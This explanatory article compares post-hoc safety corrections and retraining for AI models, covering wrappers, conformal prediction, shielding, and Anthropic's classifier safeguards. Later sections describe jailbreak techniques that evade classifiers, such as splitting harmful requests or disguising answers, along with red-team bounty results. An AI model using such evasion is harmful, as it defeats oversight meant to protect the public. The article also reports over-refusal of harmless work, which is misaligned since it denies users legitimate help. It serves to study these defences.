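# Improving a Model's Safety by Post-Hoc Correction or by Retraining, and When Each Is Appropriate

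## What is the difference between correcting a trained model and retraining it?

When a trained AI model behaves unsafely, its developers can either correct it post hoc or retrain it. Post-hoc correction changes the system's behavior without another training run, such as by adding a filter around the model or directly repairing something inside it. Retraining trains the model on data again, either for a brief extra round or from scratch. Both approaches apply to any model that learns from data, including one that sorts medical scans or loan applications, but most current work concerns large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

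### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of small calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights determine what the model does with any text it receives. Training sets the weights using an algorithm that measures the error L in the model's output and computes the gradient ∇L, which shows how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the error. The algorithm then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error. If θ stands for the weights and η for the size of the step, each update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), and a training run repeats it a very large number of times.

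Activations are the intermediate values the network computes to turn a question into an answer. It computes new activations for each question, while its weights stay the same.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes model development in stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but has not been taught how to behave. Developers then fine-tune the model in a comparatively short extra round of training. They may show it examples of good answers, including refusals of dangerous requests, or reward the answers that human raters prefer. Fine-tuning takes less computing power than pretraining but a great deal of human labour.

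Developers then build a system around the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Finally, they deploy it through an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send text to the model and get answers back. Some developers also release the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight".

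A safety fix can change the model itself or only the system around it. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. Because the two products share the same weights, all the differences in what they will do come from components outside the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November successors.

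### From the prompt to the training data

The table lists the main interventions by how far they reach into the model, starting with the shallowest.

| Intervention | Access it needs | How to undo it | When the cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | The text input | Delete the added text | On every query, as extra text to process |
| Filter inputs and outputs | The text going in and coming out | Switch the filter off | On every query, plus once to train the filter if it is a trained one |
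| Alter activations | The model's internal values while it runs | Stop altering them | Once to compute the change, then a little on every query |
| Edit weights by formula | The weights | Restore the saved original | Once |
| Add a small trained patch | The weights, some data, and hardware for training | Detach the patch, or restore the original | Once, plus a little on every query if the patch stays separate |
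| Fine-tune | The weights or a provider's fine-tuning service, plus data | Go back to an earlier saved copy | Once per round |
| Train again from filtered data | The full training data and the means to run pretraining | Go back to the old model | Once, and by far the largest |

The top two rows are wrappers, which are components around a model that check or change its inputs or outputs without changing its weights. For example, a developer can put standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every user's message, or add a few worked examples of refusing. Both methods need access only to the model's input, so they are model-agnostic, meaning they can run on any model, though they may not work equally well on all of them.

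The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes several kinds of filter: simple pattern matching, a second language model instructed to judge whether a text is harmful, classifiers trained for the purpose, and probes, which are small classifiers that read the main model's activations. A probe doesn't change the model, but building one requires access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a model over an API cannot normally do it. Trained classifiers and probes are both safety classifiers, meaning that they judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. When one flags a request or an answer, the system needs a fallback, such as refusing, asking a person to review the case, or passing the request to another model.

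One family of methods doesn't fit the table well. A language model writes by scoring every possible next word or part of a word, and these methods adjust the scores before the model picks one. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) class them as output-level methods and say they are limited to open-weight models because they need access to the scores. A filter that reads the finished answer also acts on the output, but it doesn't need the scores.

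The next two rows are internal edits, which change a finished model's activations or weights directly, without ordinary retraining. To edit activations, a developer typically computes a direction from contrasting examples, such as refusals and helpful answers, then adds it to the activations while the model runs. An edit to the weights lasts until someone restores the old copy. It replaces the weights θ with θ + Δ, where Δ is calculated in closed form, without repeated training steps. ProFS, a method that Si and colleagues describe, finds the directions in the model's internal space that are associated with toxic text and removes them from selected weights.

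A safety patch is a small, separable addition meant to correct one kind of unsafe behaviour. It may be a prefix, an adapter (a small set of extra weights) or a stored weight difference. Developers make most patches by training, but they can remove a patch later if they keep it separate from the model.

Developers cannot later remove a single lesson from a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning spreads each lesson across many weights. They can return to an earlier saved copy, but that also discards everything else the model learned in that round of training. Retraining on filtered data changes the model most deeply, because the dangerous material that the filter detects never enters the training data. Undoing any of these changes requires the developer to control the running copy, since releasing a better version does not replace weights that people have already downloaded.

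### A disputed border

Researchers do not agree on where correction stops and retraining starts. Si and colleagues define training-free methods as those that work "without gradient-based optimization", and they apply this rule to the whole system, including the guardrails. Their definition therefore excludes fine-tuning and adapters, as well as a trained safety classifier that leaves the main model unchanged. Yet it includes ProFS, which permanently rewrites the model's weights. They are interested in what someone can do quickly without a training set and many GPUs, and editing weights by formula qualifies.

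Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive and Efficient Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models*, instead use "post-hoc" for repairs made after a model's original safety training. They call their method, SafePatching, "post-hoc" remediation even though it computes its patches by gradient training on harmful data. By that definition, almost any fine-tuning of a released model would also be post-hoc. They also sort earlier work by whether it acts outside or inside the model, and they group methods that adjust word scores with training, as acting inside it.

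The Frontier Model Forum groups safety methods by purpose, so it puts filtering data before training together with targeted unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. Both aim to leave the model without a dangerous ability.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether the main model's weights changed with whether anything underwent gradient training. A new system prompt involves neither and fine-tuning involves both, so nobody argues about them. A trained classifier involves gradient training but leaves the main model's weights unchanged, while ProFS changes those weights without gradient training. A finding about "training-free" methods in Si and colleagues' sense therefore does not cover the trained classifiers Anthropic relies on for Fable 5.

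From here on, "post-hoc correction" means wrappers and internal edits, including wrappers that contain a trained classifier. "Retraining" means anything that trains the main model on data. Trained patches fall between the two because developers make them the way they fine-tune a model but can often remove them like a filter.

Companies may combine methods from several rows of the table in one product, for one purpose. The first version of the Fable 5 system card, as quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), announced hidden limits on requests for help with building frontier language models. It listed "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" as the methods, which are respectively a wrapper, a change to activations and a small trained patch. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected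 to the secrecy, and within days the company replaced the scheme with one that passes such requests to a weaker model.

### Missed harm and false refusal

Every method in the table can fail in two ways. A missed harm occurs when the system answers a request it should have declined, and a false refusal occurs when it refuses or blocks a harmless one. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process, meaning to stop a program, and is refused because of the verb. Papers on classifiers call the two errors false negatives and false positives, and many papers on language models call false refusals over-refusal.

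A safety result that gives only one of the two error rates is of little use, because a system can avoid missing any harmful requests by refusing everything, or avoid wrongful refusals by answering everything.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports how the model responded to harmful and harmless requests with and without the system prompt used on claude.ai, the company's own site. The test covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. With the prompt, the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests rose from 96.94% to 98.51%, so harmful responses fell by about half. False refusals of harmless requests on the same sensitive subjects rose from 0.01% to 0.49%.

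Whether the prompt is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a service receives a million requests on these subjects and 1,000 of them are harmful. At Anthropic's rates, the prompt would prevent about 16 harmful answers and cause about 4,800 additional refusals. The prevented harmful answers would outnumber the added refusals only if more than about 23% of the requests were harmful. But one answer that helps somebody build a weapon may outweigh any number of added refusals, whereas preventing a slightly rude joke would not justify them.

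Developers can move along this trade-off by making a filter stricter or laxer, or they can try to improve the trade-off itself. Anthropic chose a strict filter when it launched Fable 5, and blocked almost all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company left a safety margin around the content it wanted to block, so the classifier also caught requests that were very probably harmless. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards still fired in fewer than 5% of sessions across all subjects. Blocked users received an answer from the older Claude Opus 4.8, so a false alarm inconvenienced them less than a flat refusal would have.

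In August Anthropic tried to improve the trade-off itself. It rewrote the rules that define harmful biology content, used them to produce new training data and retrained the classifier, leaving the weights of Fable 5 unchanged. Biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85% in its tests, and Anthropic says it checked that the new version would still generally flag harmful and dual-use research requests. The new version still blocked professional work in virology and toxicology, but Anthropic does not count that as error because it thinks the filter should cover those subjects. The measured rate of false refusals therefore also depends on what a company decides to count as harmful.

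### Who has a choice

Khan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write in *Enmo Safety*, a study from the chipmaker Intel, that "most teams that deploy a language model cannot retrain it." Such teams pick a model from a catalogue and wrap it in a system prompt and some connecting software. The provider decides what safety the model has learned, and the deployer controls the wrapper. The study's wrapper is about 200 lines of Python that assess each request, add guidance where a rule matches, mark outside documents as untrusted and check the answer. Khan and colleagues keep an automatic update to the wrapper only if it reduces at least one of the two errors in the trade-off without making the other appreciably worse.

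A company that rents a model over an API can therefore use the methods in the first two rows of the table. Some providers also sell fine-tuning, where the customer supplies the data and the provider runs the training, possibly after screening the data for harmful content. The customer still has no access to the model's activations or weights.

Anyone who downloads a model with open weights can alter its activations, edit its weights or fine-tune it, given enough skill and hardware. They usually can't retrain it from scratch on filtered data, because that requires the original training data, which few developers publish, and the budget for a pretraining run.

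Only the original developer has every option, and even its choice may depend on how much time it has. In tests before the release of Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model did worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm that earlier models had handled correctly. It also found the model too willing to give specific guidance on using illegal drugs. In both cases, Anthropic changed the claude.ai system prompt first and left the correction in training to future models. Customers who used the model through the API without that prompt did not get the fix.

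## How can a wrapper make a model safer without changing it?

Engineers who build safety-critical systems often cannot prove that a component will always work, so they add a second component to catch its failures. They were doing this in control software by the 1990s, and researchers have since done the same for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. A classifier normally gives an answer for every input, even one unlike its training data. A wrapper can withhold doubtful answers or pass the task to a simpler, more trustworthy system.

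### Withholding doubtful answers

Researchers call the possibility of giving no answer the reject option. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, add it to existing classifiers with a wrapper called SPROUT. The bare classifier is right with probability α and wrong with probability ε = 1 − α. SPROUT withholds a share φ of the answers, which leaves a share α_w of correct answers and a share ε_w of residual errors:

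α_w + ε_w + φ = 1

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 inputs and gets 900 right, so ε = 0.10. A wrapper withholds 120 of the answers, of which 80 were wrong and 40 were right. The system now delivers 860 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so α_w = 0.86, ε_w = 0.02 and φ = 0.12. About 97.7% of the delivered answers are correct, up from 90%, but the number of correct answers has fallen from 900 to 860. No wrapper of this kind can raise that number, because it only withholds answers and doesn't correct them.

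SPROUT computes nine measures of uncertainty to find the classifier's likely errors. Some use only the classifier's output, such as the highest probability it gives to any category, or how evenly it spreads its probabilities. Others compare the input with the training data. One of these counts the input's features that fall outside their usual range. Another uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds its input and does so badly when the input is unfamiliar. The rest check whether other classifiers, or the same classifier on similar inputs, give the same answer. A random forest, a group of decision trees that vote, then uses the measures to decide whether to pass the answer on or withhold it.

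Zoppi and colleagues ran eight kinds of classifier on 33 public datasets, most of them about network attacks, faked biometric readings or failing hardware. They trained the random forest on the results from 29 datasets and tested it on the other four. Error rates in the test reached about 40% without the wrapper but always stayed below 10% with it. On one network traffic dataset, a simple statistical classifier was wrong 22.63% of the time. SPROUT withheld 22.64% of its answers, including all the wrong ones and almost no correct ones.

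SPROUT worked less well with a decision tree on a different set of network traffic. It halved the tree's errors, from 14.8% to about 7.4%, but correct answers also fell, from 85.2% to 80.2%, because about 40% of the answers it withheld had been right.

The measures that compare the answer with those of other classifiers accounted for about 87% of the total importance in the random forest, and the two measures based on the main classifier's own probabilities accounted for about 6%. SPROUT treats the main classifier as a black box, but its user still needs labelled data for the task and has to train several other classifiers on it, which limits who can use the method. Some of the measures also slow the system down considerably. A classifier's own confidence would be easier to use, but it is unreliable on inputs unlike the training data, where it matters most. Neural networks often give highly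 confident answers on such inputs, according to *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of practical safety methods.

Besides withholding answers, wrappers for classifiers can adjust decision thresholds for fairness between groups, rescale confidence scores (temperature scaling), combine the answers to many noisy copies of an input (randomised smoothing) or clean the input before the model receives it. *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues, 2019) describes a cleaner for adversarial noise, meaning tiny changes to an image that make a classifier misread it. The researchers trained the cleaner with some classifiers and then put it in front of one it had not been trained with. The new classifier's accuracy under attack rose by up to 85% on handwritten digits and up to 45%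 on small pictures of clothing, but the protection did not carry over on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Even a wrapper designed to work with any model may therefore protect only some. Vaishnavi and colleagues also note that earlier cleaners failed once attackers designed their noise to get past both the cleaner and the classifier.

### A missing answer needs a fallback

SPROUT turns wrong answers into missing ones. Zoppi and colleagues count this as a gain in safety because the surrounding system can easily notice a missing answer and react to it, whereas a wrong answer looks like any other. The size of the gain depends on the reaction. If a wrapper withholds 23% of the verdicts on network traffic, the operator has to let that traffic through with any attacks it contains, block it and perhaps cut off legitimate users, or send it to an analyst, who may not have time to look at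 so much.

SPROUT's figures make it possible to calculate a break-even point. Say that a wrong answer costs c_e and a missing one costs c_o. The wrapper saves c_e on every error it catches and pays c_o for every answer it withholds. It is worth having only if

c_o / c_e < (errors withheld) / (all answers withheld).

For the decision tree, the right-hand side is about 60%. If an analyst's time costs a tenth as much as a missed attack, the wrapper is well worth using. If a missing answer is nearly as bad as a wrong one, as it would be for an autopilot that stopped steering whenever it was unsure, the wrapper makes the system worse even though it halves the errors.

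### Choosing the error rate in advance

A user can learn SPROUT's error rate on a new task only by testing it there. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed in the late 1990s, lets the user choose an error rate beforehand. It replaces the model's single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees that the set will contain the right one at least, say, 95% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, called split conformal prediction. In their notation, α is the error rate the user will accept, not the accuracy as in SPROUT. The procedure has four steps:

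1. Collect n labelled cases that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score: one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick out the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
4. For a new case, put every label into the set whose score would be no higher than q.

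With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.05, the rank is ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95, so q is the 95th smallest score. Suppose the cases are chest scans and q is 0.80. The set then includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives a new scan probabilities of 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.30 for bronchitis and 0.15 for no disease, the set contains pneumonia and bronchitis.

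The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the new scan and the 99 calibration scans come from the same source and their order doesn't matter, the score for the new scan's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set includes the true diagnosis. The formula uses n+1 rather than n because there are n calibration scans plus the new one.

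This argument doesn't depend on how the model works or how good it is, so the guarantee holds for every model. However, a bad model produces large sets. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates note that the sets can even become infinite when the answer is a number. Having too few calibration cases also makes the sets large. With α = 0.05 and fewer than 19 cases, the rank in step 3 is higher than the number of scores, so the set must include every label.

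A conformal set can work as a safety wrapper if the system acts only when the set contains a single label and sends every other case to a fallback. But a 95% guarantee applies to the average over all cases, and the sets that miss the correct label may all be single-label ones. If only a fifth of cases produce a single label, up to a quarter of the answers the system acts on could be wrong.

Angelopoulos and Bates therefore give a separate method for the reject option, in which the system gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. The method starts from the strictest threshold and estimates a cautious upper limit on the error rate among the answers that would get through. It loosens the threshold only while that limit stays below α. This guarantees, with a high probability that the user also chooses, that the error rate among the delivered answers stays below α.

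Users also need to check which kind of error a guarantee covers. In another example from Angelopoulos and Bates, a classifier flags toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. They calibrated it on harmless comments so that it would wrongly flag no more than 10% of them. At that setting, it caught 70% of the toxic ones. A proof supports the limit on false alarms, but the 30% miss rate is only a measurement and could be higher on other comments.

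### An average over cases that resemble the old ones

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average, so it can still fail for everyone in a particular group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the prediction sets always contain the right answer for A and never for B, overall coverage is 90%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee. A developer who knows the groups in advance can calibrate separately for each, if each has enough cases. No method can guarantee 95% coverage for every individual case without further assumptions.

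The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the coverage a developer gets from a single set can be higher or lower. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the true coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. With the 99 scans in the example above, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about two percentage points around 95%.

The most serious weakness is that the guarantee requires new cases to come from the same source as the calibration cases. Suppose a hospital calibrates a model on scans of which half come from infants, but only 5% of its actual patients are infants. The symmetry argument no longer applies, because a new scan is not equally likely to take every rank. If the developers know how the mix of patients has changed, and a given scan still means the same thing as before, they can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the calibration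 cases that resemble the new patients. If they don't know how the data have changed, they can give more weight to recent cases, which often helps in practice but provides no usable guarantee. Deliberate attacks cause the same problem, because inputs crafted to fool a model don't come from the same source as the calibration cases.

The "uncertainty wrappers" of Michael Kläs and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering deal with changing conditions more directly, by attaching to each answer an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong in the current situation. For a camera that reads road signs, the wrapper might use a decision tree to group situations by rain, darkness or dirt on the lens. For each group, the developers count the model's errors on data not used in training and calculate an upper limit on the error rate at a chosen level of statistical confidence.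 If the model made no errors on 300 images taken in dry daylight, the limit at 95% confidence would be about 1%. If it made none on 30 images taken at night, the limit would be nearly 10%, because 30 images are too few to rule out a higher error rate.

A further check estimates whether the system is operating in the conditions its developers intended, since the limits mean little outside them. The limits also depend on the test images in each branch resembling real ones and on the sensors measuring the conditions correctly. The wrapper only estimates uncertainty, so the car's designers still have to choose how much is too much and what the car should do when the estimate reaches that level.

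### Handing control to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture has a built-in fallback. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it so that engineers could safely change control software while it was running (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, 1998). An advanced controller, which may be impossible to verify, normally runs the machine. A decision module switches between it and a simple baseline controller, and engineers certify the module and the baseline controller in advance. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation on the architecture describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

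The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. An aircraft in a steep dive, for example, may be too low to pull up before it has hit anything. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no safety rule, from recoverable states, from which the baseline controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. A common rule is to take the set of recoverable states, shrink it by the furthest the machine could move before the next check, and switch as soon as the machine leaves the smaller set. If the engineers have modeled the physics correctly and have verified the baseline controller and the decision module, the machine stays safe whatever the advanced controller does.

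The baseline controller only has to keep the machine safe or bring it back to safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, so it doesn't have to be able to do the advanced controller's job. In Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, the fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

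Engineers disagree about how much they need to verify beforehand. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey of the field, one school requires extensive verification of the backup controller and the switching logic, while another makes no assumptions about the backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. It replaces the advance proof with checks while the system runs, so even the backup can be a neural network. In one of its case studies, neural networks flew groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

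The monitor may itself be a learned model. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses a classifier to detect when a controller that steers by camera will fail. The classifier can also be wrong, so the paper uses conformal prediction to guarantee what share of failures it will catch. This guarantee depends on future images resembling the calibration images.

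### Shielding a learning agent

Shielding is a similar method for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. A shield that replaces actions also works on an agent that has finished learning.

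One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must not overflow. Its valve lets in up to two litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds, so opening it could add six litres before it can close. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though nothing is wrong yet. The method finds such limits by treating the task as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move. It works backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which the agent cannot be sure of avoiding them, and blocks only the actions that might lead to those states.

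Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on a simulated robot, a simulated car, the water tank and a video game. The shielded agents obeyed the safety rules and performed at least as well as the unshielded ones. But the agent itself may remain unsafe. If the shield swaps a dangerous action for a safe one and the agent collects the reward for it, the agent has no incentive to stop choosing the dangerous one. Penalizing the agent for such choices helps, but does not guarantee that it will stop. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training.

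Absolute safety often can't be guaranteed. For example, another aircraft could always fly into a delivery drone. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, describes shields that instead allow an action if the agent could still keep the risk of an accident below a set limit afterwards. Such a shield checks each action separately, so the risks can add up. In the review's example, the limit is a 10% chance of an accident within four steps, and an agent stays below it by taking a certain risky action at most once. The shield allows that action at every step because the agent could always be careful from then on, so an agent that takes it every time exceeds the limit without being blocked.

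A shield also needs a correct model of the world, because it will not block actions that lead to a dangerous state if the model labels that state harmless. Existing methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. When no safe action exists, engineers have to relax the safety requirement. They also need a fallback, such as braking or landing, in case the system leaves the safe states anyway. Finally, they have to be able to define the danger formally. A shield can keep a drone out of every state its model labels "collision", but it cannot ensure that the drone's vision system recognises the object in front of it.

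## How well do wrappers work around language models?

A shield needs a formal definition of danger, and nobody has written one for text. An explanation of how to purify a chemical may help someone do homework or build a weapon, depending on the chemical and the level of detail. Developers therefore usually train a safety classifier on examples of harmful and harmless conversations and wrap the language model in it. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two generations of such a system, called Constitutional Classifiers.

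Anthropic built the classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model answers a question it was trained to refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focused on universal jailbreaks, which work on almost every harmful question in a subject. They reasoned that an amateur who wants to make a weapon needs correct help with many steps in a row, so a jailbreak that works on only one question isn't enough.

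They illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose a step succeeds 95% of the time with full help from an unguarded model, and 50% of the time with half the detail. If the guarded model gives an attacker full help on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest, each step succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. The chance of completing 50 steps is then 0.77⁵⁰, or about 0.0002%, compared with 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, without the guard. The real gap would be smaller, because people can often retry a failed step.

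### Training classifiers from written rules

The "constitution" is a list, in plain English, of what the classifiers should block and what they should allow. The list for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining or producing certain restricted chemicals, and allows school chemistry, common medicines and cooking. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers on all these subjects. The developers then translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and add harmless requests collected by contractors. They fine-tune two language models on this data, one to check requests and the other to check answers. To change what the classifiers block, they edit the list and repeat the process, as Anthropic did with the biology rules for Fable 5.

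Chatbots show their text as they produce it, so the output classifier has to work while the main model is writing. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. In a test on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the system cut the answer off too late in 117 cases.

Anthropic first tested a prototype by red-teaming it, that is, by paying people to attack it. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took an active part, and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten. A language model graded the answers against a checklist of what an unguarded model had revealed, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. Nobody got all ten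 answers in an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product.

Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of harmless subjects, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. In an automated test, the new version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes as not statistically significant. It also raised computing costs by 23.7%, mostly because of long inputs. An average request, including the earlier conversation and any documents, was about 19,300 tokens and an average answer about 600, so about 97% of the text the classifiers read was input.

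In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of its classifier-guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had an automatic grader to tell them when they had succeeded, which a real attacker would not have. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have responded to attacks as it noticed them.

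Sharma and colleagues turned to classifiers partly because retraining models, by fine-tuning them on successful attacks, did not reliably protect them in new settings, such as when attacks moved from prose to code. They also compared defences on a sample of prompts from the bounty. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, a safety-trained model to about 14%, and the safety-trained model with both classifiers to 0.5%. The participants had written these prompts to get past a safety-trained model, so the comparison understates how well safety training works against plainly worded requests.

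### Judging the answer together with the request

The first version checked requests and answers separately, and attackers learned to exploit this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack. One splits a harmful request into pieces that look harmless on their own. The other makes the model disguise its answer so that only someone who has seen the request can understand it. These attacks can also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

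Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the request and the answer together as the model writes. They tested it in another bounty programme, which used eight questions and eventually paid up to $35,000. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old design and two in 226,000 attempts on the new one. The rate fell from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand attempts, but the new design cost 50% more to run because a larger model had to read the answers.

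### Screening everything cheaply

To reduce the computing required, the researchers built a cascade in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier, which decides whether to block them. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one only uses some extra computing and the user never notices it.

In their system, the first classifier costs about a third as much per exchange as the second and escalates about 10% of the traffic. If the second costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

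1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.433 units.

The first stage accounts for 77% of this compute (0.333). Escalating fewer exchanges could therefore save at most the other 23%, and saving more would require a more efficient first stage. Cunningham and colleagues report that the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a newer and more efficient second-stage classifier would have cut compute threefold by itself.

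They found a cheaper first stage in a linear probe, which reuses the activations the main model has already computed. The probe calculates

p = σ(w · a + b),

where a stands for the activations at a given token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. For Gemma 3 27B, a model with open weights, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

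Two changes to the training made the probe accurate enough. The first averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger it. The second gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. The training labels apply to whole conversations, so a harmless opening is labeled harmful if the answer that follows it is harmful. Without the weighting, the probe would learn to give such openings high scores as well.

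The probe and the separate classifier tend to miss different attacks, so they work better together than either does alone. In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

| System | Computing cost, old design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
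|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system uses about 40 times less compute, but they compare it with the exchange classifier, the most compute-intensive design in the table. It uses about 29 times less than the old design. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% of that used for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

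In a month-long trial in December 2025, the final system flagged 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop in refusals from the 2025 figure of 0.38 points. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran the old design themselves, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and by that measure refusals fell by about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more traffic than the cascade without a probe.

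The evidence that the final system is harder to break is also weaker than it looks. If the final system had the old design's vulnerability rate, red-teamers would be expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the cascade's rate, the expected number is only 1.7. Still, the developers made the system far cheaper, and the figures give no sign that this weakened it.

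A bounty programme also measures only what its participants can do. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Participants also found none for the final system in more than 1,700 hours of attempts.

### Why most flags are false alarms

A flag rate of 0.05% sounds tiny, but harmful requests of this kind may be much rarer still. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are truly harmful, and the classifier catches 95 of those. At a flag rate of 0.05% it raises 5,000 flags, so the share of flags that are correct is

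95 / 5,000 = 1.9%.

The other 4,905 flags are false alarms. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise the share of correct flags only to about 2%. At the same rate of false alarms, half the flags would be correct only if the service had more than 5,000 harmful exchanges, or about one in every 1,900.

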